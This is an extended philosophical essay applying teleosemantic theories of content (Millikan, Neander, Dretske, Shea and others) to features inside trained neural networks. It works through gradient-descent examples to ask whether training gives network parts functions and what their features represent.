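The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a species as a counterexample to consumer theories. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them a brain state that red things trigger and that makes it approach them. Kimu with the mutation climb hills at dawn to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, because that is the condition under which climbing the hill helped. Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red instead. A kimu would walk over to a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf, and might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it.

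Neander's theory gives his answer. She argues that sensory systems have *response functions*, meaning that selection kept them for being caused by one thing to produce another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her theory gives a sensory state $R$ the content that $C$ is present, rather than some nearer cause, under two conditions:

- Selection favoured the system for producing $R$ in response to $C$.
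- If selection also favoured it for producing $R$ in response to the nearer cause, this was because doing so was a means of responding to $C$, and not the other way round.

The first condition rules out the absence of snorf as the content, because the kimu's eyes were never sensitive to it and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. The second condition is meant to solve the problem of the causal chain. A visual system responds to objects by responding to light, not the other way round.

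The two kinds of theory also disagree about our horse feature. Suppose the earlier layers respond only to a horse-like outline and cannot tell a horse from a cow in the dark. On Neander's theory, the feature then represents something with that outline, so it is accurate when a cow in the dark activates it. It would still be wrong if random noise or an experimenter's steering activated it. A researcher who follows Neander should study what activates the feature by changing one property of the input at a time, and then ask whether training preserved that sensitivity because it was useful.

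Neither answer is obviously right for a network. Papineau replies to Pietroski that we are inclined to imagine the kimu with general-purpose vision, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. If the state guided many behaviours with different ends, a consumer theory could count it as representing red. If it only sends them uphill and away from predators, "no snorf here" seems less strange. This suggests checking how many different things a network does with a feature. If only the mane-painter uses the feature, "horse" is a reasonable candidate on a consumer theory. If other components use the same activation to draw shadows and outlines, it more plausibly represents something about shape.

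Neander's theory also has a narrower scope, since it covers perception and she does not claim that it extends to every thought. As Millikan has noted, tomorrow never causes anyone to think about tomorrow. Todd Ganson objects that the theory has trouble even with some perceptual states, because we judge distance partly from cues that are statistically related to distance but not caused by it. Many of the contents that researchers ascribe to language models are abstract or concern the future, so applying Neander's theory to them would require extending it considerably.

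### Dretske on learning

Dretske came to agree that an account of representation needs function as well as information. In 1986 he proposed that a state represents what it has the function of *indicating*, where a state can indicate only what is so. A state can fail to perform this function, which makes error possible. But Dretske saw a difficulty in the case of some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them along the earth's magnetic field, down towards the low-oxygen water where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. A state inside the bacterium may then have misrepresented where the oxygen-free water is, or it may have correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured the magnets for indicating both, so the selection history does not seem to settle which of them the state represents.

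He responded by requiring learning. If a creature can keep acquiring new ways of detecting the same thing, no fixed list of nearer causes will cover every way the state can arise, so the state more plausibly represents the more distant thing. This argument is disputed, and it seems to imply that innate senses cannot misrepresent.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske no longer seems to require learning for definite content in general, but he still requires it for content that explains behaviour. A rat gets food for pressing a bar when a light is on. Before training, the rat has an internal state that indicates the light, but the state has no influence on bar-pressing. Conditioning connects the state to bar-pressing *because* the state indicates the light. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and from then on it represents that the light is on. The state's physical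 properties trigger each press, while the fact that it indicates the light explains why the rat's brain came to be wired so that the state causes pressing.

On this view, the evidence for what a network's detector represents comes from the learning that connected it to its effects. Researchers could use copies of the network saved during training to check whether the horse feature indicated horses before it influenced output about manes, and which examples strengthened the connection. Fodor's objection about cows met during learning applies here too, because if cows already activated the feature at that stage, it would acquire the function of indicating something wider than horses. The rat's detector was in place before conditioning put it to use, but gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so a network's detector and its connection to the output may develop at the same time. Learning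 would then have no earlier indicator to recruit, and Dretske's theory would need some revision before it applied.

### Whether function explains content

All these theories assume that facts about function can amount to facts about content. A critic can accept their accounts of selection and still question this assumption. For example, the bacteria's magnets turn them along the field, there is less oxygen in that direction, and their ancestors survived because they turned that way. This explains what the bacteria do and why, without mentioning representation. Tyler Burge argues on such grounds that teleosemantics ascribes representations too widely, since ascribing them to bacteria and plants explains nothing more about them.

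Some defenders of selection-based theories accept that these theories attribute representations to bacteria, while others add a condition. Peter Schulte, for example, requires producers of sensory representations to have constancy mechanisms, like those that let us see a person walking away as staying the same size while their image on the retina shrinks. We could test networks for such mechanisms by checking whether a feature stays active when an object's distance or lighting changes. The condition gives representation a more distinctive role than it has in bacteria, but a critic could still describe the constancy mechanism in purely causal terms.

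A better reply is that we need content to explain why actions succeed. Papineau concedes that we do not need it to explain bodily movements, since causes inside the head are enough for that. If someone believes there are lobsters in a bay, the belief explains why they put their traps there, and its truth explains why they catch lobsters. The same pattern recurs in many actions that have little else in common.

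Peter Godfrey-Smith and Nicholas Shea have argued that standard teleosemantics makes it circular to explain an action's success by the truth of a representation. If a call is true just when the condition for its success holds, then "the monkey escaped because the call was true" appears to mean that it escaped because the condition for escaping held. Shea proposed infotel semantics to avoid this problem. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, argues that the standard theory can answer the charge and that infotel semantics does no better.

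The circle looks less serious once the condition is specified. The fact that looking up saves monkeys when there is an eagle is informative, and someone could discover it without any theory of content. But then the eagle and the looking up explain much of the monkeys' survival, and the word "true" mainly connects this case with others of the same form. This connection is still useful when a state guides many different actions, but less so for a feature with a single effect, where content adds little to a description of the cause, the effect and the training history. Dretske's theory faces a related difficulty, because what the rat's state indicated during conditioning explains the new wiring, and the state acquired its content only as a result.

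Another objection is that selection favours useful states, and false states can be useful. Papineau considers the idea that most people overestimate their social standing and are more enterprising as a result. If so, selection might favour the belief because it is false. He answers that such a belief has two functions. It boosts confidence, and it guides action towards whatever the person currently wants. Only the second function fixes its content. For example, somebody who enters a popularity contest to win money needs to be right about how popular they are. This answer is reasonable, but it means that to work out a state's content, we need to know which of its functions is representational as well as why selection kept it.

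### States that are always wrong

Participants in this debate agree that a state can be wrong occasionally, or even most of the time. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Angela Mendelovici (2016) questions the connection between content and success by considering states that are wrong every time and in the same way. A state reliably misrepresents a property $P$ if it represents $P$, everything the organism uses it to ascribe $P$ to lacks $P$, and the organism regularly makes these ascriptions in the same kind of situation.

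Colour might be an example. Some philosophers think that nothing is really coloured. If they are right, ripe tomatoes still make us see red, and seeing red still helps us find them, but our experiences of colour are always false. Mendelovici calls such a case *clean* if the state is also useful, persists across generations and has a robust causal link to something in the world, such as the way surfaces reflect light.

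Mendelovici argues that teleosemantic theories allow a state to be false only when something else has gone wrong as well. These theories fix a state's content by the conditions in which it helped its users, so the state is true whenever it occurs in those conditions. A change of environment can make it false for a while. But if the state is useful in the new environment, selection will begin to preserve it for its new use, and its content will change to match.

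Artiga, in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, had replied to an earlier version of the argument, which required only that most of the ascriptions be false. Cockroaches flee when hairs on their abdomen detect fast-moving air, though there is usually no predator. Teleosemantics can treat nearly all of these alarms as false, since the occasional real predator explains why the mechanism exists. Mendelovici responded by changing "most or all" to "all". Artiga also pointed out that a toad raised in a laboratory on moving pellets could mistake them for prey all its life, because selection takes much longer than a lifetime to change the content.

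He agrees that teleosemantics rules out cases in which a state represents $P$ although a different property, $Q$, explains why selection kept it. But he thinks this only restates the theory, so it can't be an objection. Mendelovici rightly answers that a consequence can be unacceptable however directly it follows. The dispute therefore depends on her reasons for thinking that such cases are possible.

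One metaphysical objection to teleosemantics is that it makes realism too easy to establish. If we successfully represent redness, the theory implies that redness exists or has existed, and it seems too easy to settle a question about the world by examining our own states. Artiga replies that scientists routinely reason this way. For example, the hypothesis that mammals evolved a fear of spiders implies that there were enough dangerous spiders to make the fear worthwhile, and critics object that only about 0.1% of the world's 35,000 spider species are poisonous. Introspection also can't tell us what our colour experiences represent, because that depends on what they were selected for. If science found that they had never tracked anything, teleosemantics would imply that they were not representations at all. This answers the objection, though few people will find it easy to believe that seeing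 red represents nothing.

Mendelovici's other reason is psychological. Our sense of how heavy things are helps us sort and recognise them, but it also leads people to expect that something hard to lift on Earth would be hard to lift on the Moon. A natural explanation is that we represent heaviness as a property of the object, although the state actually tracks a relation between the object and the planet. She claims only that a theory of content shouldn't rule this explanation out in advance. I think this is the stronger reason, because the mistaken inferences provide evidence about content without relying on intuition. A defender of teleosemantics could reply that the mistake occurs in later reasoning rather than in the perceptual state, but would then have to show that the two are separate.

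The same issue would arise for a language model trained on many astrology texts. Suppose that a feature is active whenever a text discusses the influence of Mars on someone's temper, and that it helps the model predict the next words. Mars has no such influence, so the influence cannot explain why training kept the feature. If the feature gets its content directly from its selected function, it must represent something else, perhaps a pattern in what astrologers write, and it may be accurate. To say that it represents the influence of Mars, and is always wrong, a defender of teleosemantics would have to build that content out of simpler ones, such as Mars, causing and anger. Mendelovici's argument leaves this option open, since it concerns only states that get their content directly from what they track. But the option would require evidence that the model composes the feature from those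 parts.

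## Whether training gives a network's parts functions

So far we have assumed that gradient descent can give a feature a function, as natural selection gave the heart one. Defenders of teleosemantics usually allow functions to come from natural selection or from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "some other similar process". Whether training is similar enough depends on which parts of natural selection matter for producing functions.

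### Variation, copying and persistence

Natural selection requires a population whose members differ in heritable ways that affect how many offspring they leave. Ordinary training involves one network at a time. Gradient descent adjusts its weights at each step, and the networks that other adjustments would have produced never exist. We could call each updated network a modified copy of the previous one, but each has exactly one successor, so none leaves more copies than another. Differential reproduction occurs only if developers train several networks and copy the best one onto their servers, and then they are choosing among whole networks rather than parts.

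If functions require differential reproduction, gradient descent alone gives a network's parts no functions. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, argue that this requirement is arbitrary. They imagine a rat with two synapses onto a neuron that triggers feeding. One passes on signals from a cell that responds to red things, the other from a cell that responds to blue things. The rat gets food when it tries red things but not when it tries blue things, so its brain keeps the first synapse and eliminates the second. Nothing has copied the first synapse, but it persists because it caused feeding, so Garson and Papineau say that causing feeding is its function. On their definition, a trait's function is the effect that contributed to its differential reproduction or its differential persistence.

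They were answering Kingsbury (2008), who had objected that a process of this kind merely sorts things. Someone who considers two hypotheses and keeps one has sorted them, but neither hypothesis has reproduced. Persistence alone does seem insufficient for a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks the function of their hardness is to resist erosion. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, requires the competing items to form a population, meaning a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Rocks on a beach generally don't meet this requirement, because one rock's survival doesn't affect another's.

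Millikan's theory offers a different route, because it lets an item inherit a function from the device that made it, as a chameleon's new shade of brown does. Roloff writes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson thinks Millikan's theory still cannot give functions to the products of neural selection and conditioning. If it can, a weight might inherit its function from the training algorithm. But the algorithm is an artefact, and if its function comes from the engineers who wrote it, the weight's function depends on their intentions. Shea's theory, which the next section discusses, counts learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right.

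### A single weight

We can see what training would have to contribute by following one connection. Take the 1,000 images again, with 100 horses, 20 cows at night and 880 other pictures. The feature $f$ equals 1 on the first 120 and 0 on the rest. Suppose that $f$ is fixed and that training adjusts only the weight $w$ that connects it to an output, $\hat{y} = wf$. The target $y$ is 1 for horses and 0 for everything else, and the loss on an image is $\tfrac{1}{2}(wf - y)^2$. Each image then pushes $w$ by an amount proportional to

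$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (y - wf)f.$$

This is $1-w$ for a horse, $-w$ for a cow at night, and zero for any other image. The pushes balance when $100(1-w) = 20w$, so $w$ settles at $5/6$.

| Images | Number | Push on $w$ per image when $w=0$ | Push on $w$ per image when $w=5/6$ | Change in total loss as $w$ goes from 0 to 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 100 | +1 | +0.17 | −48.6 |
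| Cows at night | 20 | 0 | −0.83 | +6.9 |
| Others | 880 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature fires in the same way for horses and cows, so a list of the images that activate it would not distinguish them, but the training record does. Horse images strengthened the connection and maintained it, while cow images weakened it throughout training. Without the horses $w$ would fall to zero, and without the cows it would rise to 1. If the frequencies changed to 20 horses and 100 cows, $w$ would settle at $1/6$, a weak connection, but horse images would still be the only ones that strengthened it. This lets a selectionist say that the connection is for responding to horses, and that its effect on the cows is a harmful side effect.

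The size of a push can mislead because it measures the remaining error, not how much the connection has helped. A horse image that the network already scores perfectly exerts no push, so a researcher who looked only at the last few steps of training could miss the examples that mattered most. It is safer to add up the pushes over all of training, or to delete the connection and see on which examples the loss rises.

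We can add a second feature, $g$, which fires for all the horses and nothing else, and whose weight, $u$, starts at zero. The output becomes $wf + ug$, and each horse changes both weights by $1 - w - u$. As $u$ grows, the horses push $w$ up less and less, while the cows keep pushing it down. Training ends with $u = 1$ and $w = 0$. So the two connections affect each other's persistence, as Garson requires of a population, and the outcome closely resembles what happens to the rat's two synapses.

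### What the record leaves open

In this example the trainers set the standard of success. If they had labelled ten donkeys as horses and $f$ fired for donkeys too, the donkeys would have increased $w$ as the horses did. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes an imaginary program, SmartCredit, trained to reproduce the scores that human assessors gave to millions of past loan applicants. Strictly, its training rewarded agreement with the assessors, so if they were prejudiced, connections that picked up on the prejudice also lowered the loss.

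The function of $w$ need not depend on the teacher's intentions that Fodor complained about, even though people who can think about horses wrote the labels. Selection often depends on someone's mind without making the resulting function a matter of opinion. Peahens' preferences shaped the peacock's tail, but what the tail is for does not depend on what any peahen now thinks. Similarly, the history of $w$ depends on which images had the target 1, whatever the reason for it. The donkeys raise a different problem, which is that the history follows the labels even where they misdescribe the animals. The history also cannot separate two properties that always occurred together in training, a difficulty that the section on error discusses.

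The output of 5/6 is exactly the proportion of horses among the images that activate the feature, because squared loss pulls an output towards the average of its targets. Someone who forecasts rain with a probability of 5/6 is not mistaken just because the day stays dry. Likewise, an output of 5/6 for a cow at night may be a correct estimate based on a fallible cue, in which case $f$ could be accurate evidence of a horse-like outline rather than a false report of a horse.

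We learn a little more if training can change $f$ too. The push on the feature's activity is $(y - wf)w$, which at $w = 5/6$ is about +0.14 for each horse and −0.69 for each cow at night. Training would therefore reduce the feature's response to cows wherever the earlier layers could learn to tell the animals apart. This shows that firing for cows increased the error and was not part of what training preserved. It doesn't show that firing means a horse is present, since a better cue would be useful on the evidential reading too. To decide between the readings, we have to look at how later stages use the feature. An image generator that paints a complete mane whenever the feature fires is treating the animal as a horse, while one that leaves the neck blurred until other features also indicate a horse seems to be treating the firing as evidence.

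### Updates that have a direction

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models' activations meet the teleosemantic condition for representing things. Gradient descent moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss, whereas mutations occur whether or not they would help. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the crucial disanalogy with natural selection, but argue that it does not matter to teleosemantics, since both processes create "a clear sense of a goal" and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

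Settling where some quantity is lowest is not enough to give something a function. A marble in a bowl does this too, and people often picture gradient descent this way, but being at the bottom is not the marble's function. A better reply is that the connection's effects help explain its weight. The slope that moves $w$ depends on what the connection does to the output on particular images, and we cannot explain why $w$ ended up at 5/6 instead of 0 without mentioning that it brings the output closer to 1 when there is a horse. No comparable effect of the marble explains where it stops. If anything, the direction of the updates extends this kind of explanation, because usefulness explains how a mutation spreads but not how it first arose, while in training it helps to explain both why a change occurs and why it lasts.

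The comparison fits less well at the start of training. When $w$ is zero, the connection has not yet affected any output, but training on the horses already increases it, because the gradient measures what a slightly larger weight *would* do. The rat's synapse, by contrast, had to cause feeding before the brain could keep it for doing so. On a theory that ties functions to past effects, $w$ can acquire its function only after it has affected outputs and training has continued to maintain it.

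It also matters whether anything threatens the connection. If there were no cows, $w$ would reach 1 and stay there through inertia, so it would be odd to say that its usefulness was keeping it in place. Many training procedures include *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If decay adds $\lambda w$ to the average gradient, our weight settles at

$$w = \frac{100}{120 + 1000\lambda},$$

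which is 2/3 when $\lambda = 0.03$. Without horses it would now dwindle to zero even if there were no cows. Under weight decay, then, a connection that lasts usually lasts because of something it does.

Garson (2012), in *Function, selection, and construction in the brain*, gives a reason to care about such details by contrasting neural selection, which he thinks gives structures functions, with neural construction, in which structures form in some other way. A weight that grows in response to its own error signal looks more like construction than like the survival of one variant over another. But the case with $f$ and $g$ shows that gradient descent can do both, since building up $u$ drives out $w$. Gradient descent does not meet the definition that requires differential reproduction. It meets the persistence definition fairly well where connections compete or weights decay, and less clearly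 elsewhere. If learning from feedback is enough to give structures functions, gradient descent qualifies in all these cases.

### Parts, wholes and by-products

A critic can accept all this and still deny that training gives functions to the parts of a large network, because the loss is a single number that scores the whole network. In Cappelen and Dever's story, a loan applicant named Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit and asks what its output of 13,483 means. The bank replies that it gets information only from the network as a whole, and that no particular point in the network means anything.

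The objection that training acts only on the whole network applies to natural selection too, since animals live or die as wholes. Biologists still assign functions to hearts, because differences in hearts affected survival. Training can support finer distinctions. *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (2015) uses a distinction between black boxes, which return only the value of a function at a chosen point, and grey boxes, which also return its gradient. An animal's fate resembles the output of a black box, whereas gradient descent gets a separate number for each weight. The paper proposes that a representation is a function that locally solves an optimisation problem, so the thing to assess is the part rather than the whole network. This definition of representation is not very informative, because almost any trained layer would satisfy it, but it does answer the objection.

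The separate numbers are not independent, however. The gradient for one weight takes all the others as given, and the example with $g$ shows how much they can matter. A direction found by a sparse autoencoder raises a further difficulty, since training adjusted weights and never adjusted that direction as such. We can still ask how the direction contributed. If an activation vector $h$ contains the unit direction $d$ with strength $a$, deleting it changes the loss on that example by roughly

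$$\Delta L \approx -a\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \cdot d\right).$$

A positive value means that the direction was helping. Researchers could calculate this value, or actually delete the direction, for many training examples at many stages of training. The results would show on which examples and at which stages the direction helped, but they would depend on the autoencoder having divided the activations in a way that matches how later layers use them.

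Other features may be by-products, like the thumping of the heart. After $g$ has taken over, $f$ still fires for horses and cows at night and still carries 0.39 bits of information about horses, but it contributes nothing to the output, so it has no function there. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a similar possibility in Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the moves determine the board, so the activations might have stored only the moves, and the probes might have computed the board from them. Information about the board would then be a by-product of storing the moves. Li and colleagues' interventions are evidence against this. If the model does use a board state, it is easy to see why training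 would favour it, because the legal moves depend on where the pieces are.

### Watching features form

Selectionist claims are historical, so the most direct test is to look at the history. The clearest case that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss is a network that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which 10 o'clock plus 4 hours is 2 o'clock. At first the network memorised the training problems, scoring 100% on them but poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on both. It had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add by moving around it. The memorising components then disappeared.

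The disappearance of the memorising parts is as interesting for a theory of function as the algorithm is. The memorised answers were still correct, but another mechanism had begun to do the same job, and training included weight decay, which penalises keeping two mechanisms where one will do. This is differential persistence in a real network. It suggests that the memorising parts once had the function of producing the right answers to particular problems, and that they were replaced by a mechanism that produced the right answers with a smaller penalty. An analysis of the finished network alone would have revealed only the replacement. The case is unusually tractable, though, because the network was small and the researchers could write down the mathematics it had learned.

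In a large language model, it is harder to tell whether a feature at one stage of training is the same as a feature at another. One method is to train a single dictionary on several saved copies of the model at once, so that each entry has a direction in every copy. This can show when an entry appeared and whether it later changed or vanished, but timing alone is little evidence of function. If a feature for horses appears just as the model gets better at describing horses, the feature may have caused the improvement, or something else may have caused both. To find out, an experimenter would have to delete the feature at each stage and measure the loss on particular kinds of text.

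An experimenter can trace a feature to its training data by leaving out some examples and training again, or by estimating the result of doing so mathematically. But an example can influence a connection without supporting it. Images of horses and images of cows at night both influence $w$, so a list of the most influential images would contain both. Only the sign of the effect distinguishes the images that sustained the connection from those that opposed it. Even a supporting example may have acted indirectly, by shaping an earlier layer on which many features depend.

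### Whether selection presupposes use

A more basic objection is that teleosemantics does not explain how a physical system first comes to have representations. Wu (2026) raises it in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. Wu accepts that natural selection can operate without representations, but argues that teleosemantics applies only to states with the right kind of downstream use. If selection kept a state because it reliably guided behaviour, that state was already part of an organisation that used it as a guide. Teleosemantics can then explain what the state represents, but it assumes the kind of system whose origin we wanted to explain.

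Wu anticipates the reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Classical geneticists could take the gene for granted when explaining inheritance because inheritance was a different phenomenon. Wu thinks that appealing to organised use to explain the first representation is more like appealing to genetic replication to explain the first replicator.

A small example of gradient descent lets us examine the step where Wu locates the problem. Suppose that an early weight $v$ links a horse-like outline to a hidden unit, and a later weight $w$ links that unit to the output, so that $\hat{y} = wv$ when the outline is present. If the target output is $y$, the push on $v$ is $(y - wv)w$ and the push on $w$ is $(y - wv)v$. If both weights start at exactly zero, neither ever changes, so Wu is right that production cannot be selected without some later effect. But that effect need not be organised.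 Suppose random initialisation sets both weights to 0.1, and the target for a horse is 1. The output is then 0.01, and each weight receives an upward push of about 0.1. As either weight grows, it strengthens the push on the other. Producer and consumer therefore develop together from an arbitrary causal link that nobody would call a use of information.

This weakens the charge of circularity, because we can describe every stage without mentioning content. But it does not settle when the hidden unit began to represent something, and a selectionist may have to accept that there is no sharp answer. Wu would probably also deny that the finished unit counts as a representation. Wu requires that a state's use be sensitive to what the state is *about*, and that its failures count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just by an observer's standards. A signal does register failure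 during training, but the training procedure computes it, and it is usually gone once the network is in use. Wu's requirement is stronger than the one teleosemantics was meant to meet, since a heart can malfunction without anything in the body registering it.

Wu does not claim to have shown that language models lack such states. Wu's evidence is that models did well where statistical patterns pointed to the right answer and did poorly where they did not. This evidence comes from evaluations published in 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable. It also concerns behaviour, and the objection to teleosemantics does not depend on it.

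### Word2Vec and the condition that explains success

Even if training does create functions, we still have to work out which condition in the world or in the text explains why a state was useful. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, does this for a particular algorithm, Word2Vec, which the engineer Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. It gives each word a vector, or *embedding*, and adjusts the vectors so that they predict which words occur near one another. In one common version, $v$ is the vector for a word, $u_c$ is the vector for a word that really occurred nearby, and $u_n$ is the vector for a word picked at random. Each step makes the change

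$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\left[(1 - \sigma(u_c \cdot v))\,u_c - \sigma(u_n \cdot v)\,u_n\right],$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. Real neighbours pull the vector towards them and random words push it away, much as horses and cows at night acted on $w$.

Mallory applies a consumer theory and concludes that an embedding describes a fact about the contexts in which a word appears. Such a theory leads to this conclusion because the step that uses the vector for "horse" multiplies it by other words' vectors to score those words as neighbours. The scoring succeeds when "horse" does occur near those words, whether or not any horse is present. Mallory also classes embeddings as what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe how things are and direct what to do.

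This account explains the well-known result that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Mallory argues that changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they represent, as moving across a map corresponds to moving across the land. On this reading, the shift from "man" to "woman" represents a change in which words tend to appear nearby. The account also distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features, so the two need separate arguments.

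Goldstein and Levinstein expect larger models to track more than Word2Vec does. They argue that training on text can select for tracking the world, because predicting the next word of a physics textbook is easier for a system that tracks some physics. Mallory's analysis doesn't rule this out, because it concerns Word2Vec, a much simpler algorithm with no mechanism for combining the words of a passage. In both cases, assigning a function to a state requires identifying what distinguishes the examples on which the state lowered the loss, and for a language model that remains disputed.

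### Functions that change or compete

Developers usually train a language model on more than one objective. Pre-training rewards predicting text, and fine-tuning then rewards answers that people rate highly. A feature that pre-training kept because it helped predict insults might survive fine-tuning because it helps the model decline to write them. In our smaller example, suppose that after $w$ reaches 5/6 the trainers change the target to 1 for every large animal. The cows at night now push the weight up too, and it rises to 1. If only recent selection counts, as with the penguin's flippers, the connection gradually acquires a new function, though the change doesn't happen at any particular step.

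In-context learning is different because it does not change the weights. If a user writes that "blick" means a brown horse and the model then uses the word correctly, no training has selected the activations that carry the new meaning. They could still have a function, as the chameleon's new colour does, if training kept the mechanism that produces them because it was good at learning definitions from text. Their content would then come partly from the weights' history and partly from what the user wrote.

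Cappelen and Dever use an example to show how much the content of a program's outputs can change when its scoring changes. A bank first trains a program to spot borrowers who will default. Next it scores the program by how much money its decisions lose, and the program begins to predict defaults less accurately. Cappelen and Dever point out that this makes its answers mistaken only if its "yes" still means that a loan is safe from default. If the program now detects costly defaults, it may have become more accurate. Finally, the bank scores the program by the bank's overall financial health, and nobody can say what the program detects.

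The training objective explains why the program detects a certain property, but it doesn't identify that property. The last round of training rewarded the program for finding loans that will improve the bank's finances, so we might say that it looks for such loans. Cappelen and Dever compare this to a human adviser who gives the same reply when asked for a method. The adviser must be looking for some other property, and looking for it because it helps the bank. The comparison is right, and the point applies to language models as well. Every useful part of a pre-trained model helps to predict the next token, so that description cannot distinguish one part's content from another's.

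Cappelen and Dever use teleological ideas for a narrower purpose, which is to explain what could make SmartCredit's output a judgement that Lucie is high risk, and not just a mention of Lucie beside a mention of high risk. They suggest that a state applies a property to a thing if the state has the function of producing judgements that guide action. They leave open where this function comes from, but list as candidates the designers' intentions, something like the system's own survival, and the goals of the people and the program taken together. Gradient descent could be a fourth source.

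*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, bases functions on people's intentions. It proposes that a system has the *deployment function* of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to this. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even though it learned by predicting text. Hurshman (2024) had argued that the components of opaque networks cannot get functions from intentions, because engineers do not know what the components do. The abstract's counterexample is the concrete that ancient Romans used in seawater, which lasts because minerals inside it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last, and the minerals served that purpose by forming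 them.

According to the abstract, this suits interpretability better than training history does, since researchers mostly want to know how a model will perform at its present job, which is true of much of the field. Umeå University's announcement of a talk on Word2Vec lists the role of intentions in the functions of artefacts among the questions still under debate. But deployment functions change with the user. If one customer uses our horse detector to count horses and another uses it to keep all large animals off a railway line, firing at a cow is a mistake for the first and a success for the second, even though nothing inside the network differs. Deployment functions also depend on people's thoughts, so they could not provide the general explanation of content that teleosemantics sought, though they might be enough for a tool.

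A component can have one kind of function without the other. Many texts repeat the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains, and a feature that promotes this claim would have lowered the loss whenever the myth came next, so training would have favoured it. When the same model answers a question about the brain, the feature makes a correct answer less likely. The feature is not malfunctioning by the abstract's definition, because a component has a deployment function only if it contributes to the system's purpose, and this one never did. The training history explains why the feature is there, but not why it is a problem, which depends on what people now use the model for.

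## Content relative to a task

If a feature helps a model to predict text but makes its answers worse, we can't say whether the feature has gone wrong until we know what the model is supposed to be doing. Shea builds this dependence into a theory of content called *varitel semantics* in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), having sketched the idea in *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013). On this theory, a system's relations to its surroundings fix its task, an internal algorithm performs the task, and the contents of the system's states explain how an algorithm of that kind can perform it. The theory gives sufficient conditions for content and is meant to cover unconscious processing, not beliefs or conscious experience.

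### Task functions

A *task function* is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that either some process has stabilised or a designer intended.

To be robust, a system must produce the outcome in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder gets to the nuts from many starting points, despite the wind and its own slips. A ball that shakes itself to the bottom of a crater also does so from many starting points, but Shea excludes it because its behaviour is not a response to any input.

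An outcome can become stabilised in three ways. Producing it may have contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems of that kind, to the survival of an individual organism, or, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it again. Shea gives a list because general formulas are too broad. If any effect that explains why a thing still exists were a function, leaking would be a function of a gas hose whose fumes poison everyone who comes to mend it.

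Learning from feedback counts as stabilisation, regardless of what evolution selected for. One of Shea's examples is an artificial network that learns to sort objects into boxes. Training replaces the connections that tend to produce wrong choices and keeps those that produce right ones. Dretske's theory had trouble with such networks because it required a state to indicate something before learning gave it a use. Shea's theory allows the correlation and its use to develop together. Because stabilisation depends on history, a chance duplicate of a trained network would at first have no task functions. A later section examines this consequence.

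### Exploitable information and unmediated explanation

A state with content must also carry *exploitable correlational information*. Within some region, such as the setting in which the system learned, the state $R$ must raise the probability of a condition $C$,

$$P(C \mid R) > P(C),$$

or else lower it, and a single reason must account for the correlation throughout the region. Shea imagines someone who finds that meat of a certain shade of green makes people ill, and who then avoids leaves of the same shade. If the leaves happen to be poisonous for an unrelated reason, the person has been lucky, because the correlation in meat gave no grounds for expecting one in leaves.

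This condition is far weaker than Dretske's, which requires a probability of 1. When our horse feature fires, the probability of a horse rises from 0.10 to 0.83, and the probability of a cow at night rises from 0.02 to 0.17. The feature carries exploitable information about both, as well as about outlines and pixels, so something else must determine which of these it represents.

On Shea's account, a state represents $C$ if the information it carries about $C$ plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions through an algorithm that its parts carry out. This means explaining how the outcome became stabilised, how the system produces it robustly, or both. The role is mediated if the explanation also needs a correlation between $C$ and some further condition. For example, the cells that trigger a frog's snap correlate with small dark things, but this helps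 to explain how frogs feed only if we add that small dark things are often flies. The cells' correlation with flies needs no such addition, so flies are the better candidate for what the cells represent.

Similarly, the horse feature's correlation with horses explains why an image generator that uses it paints manes in the right places. The feature correlates more tightly with a horse-like outline, but to explain the generator's success from that correlation, we would have to add that most things with this outline are horses. On this theory, the feature therefore represents horses, even if the earlier layers respond only to the outline. On Neander's theory, it would then represent the outline.

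The word "unmediated" rules out intermediate steps in the world, but not inside the system. In the sorting network, input units respond to properties such as size and brightness, each hidden unit responds to one particular object, and output units respond to the object's category. A hidden unit correlates more strongly with a combination of visual properties than with the object that has them, yet Shea takes it to represent the object. The sequence from properties to object to category explains how the network sorts, and this explanation would lose a step if we gave two layers the same content.

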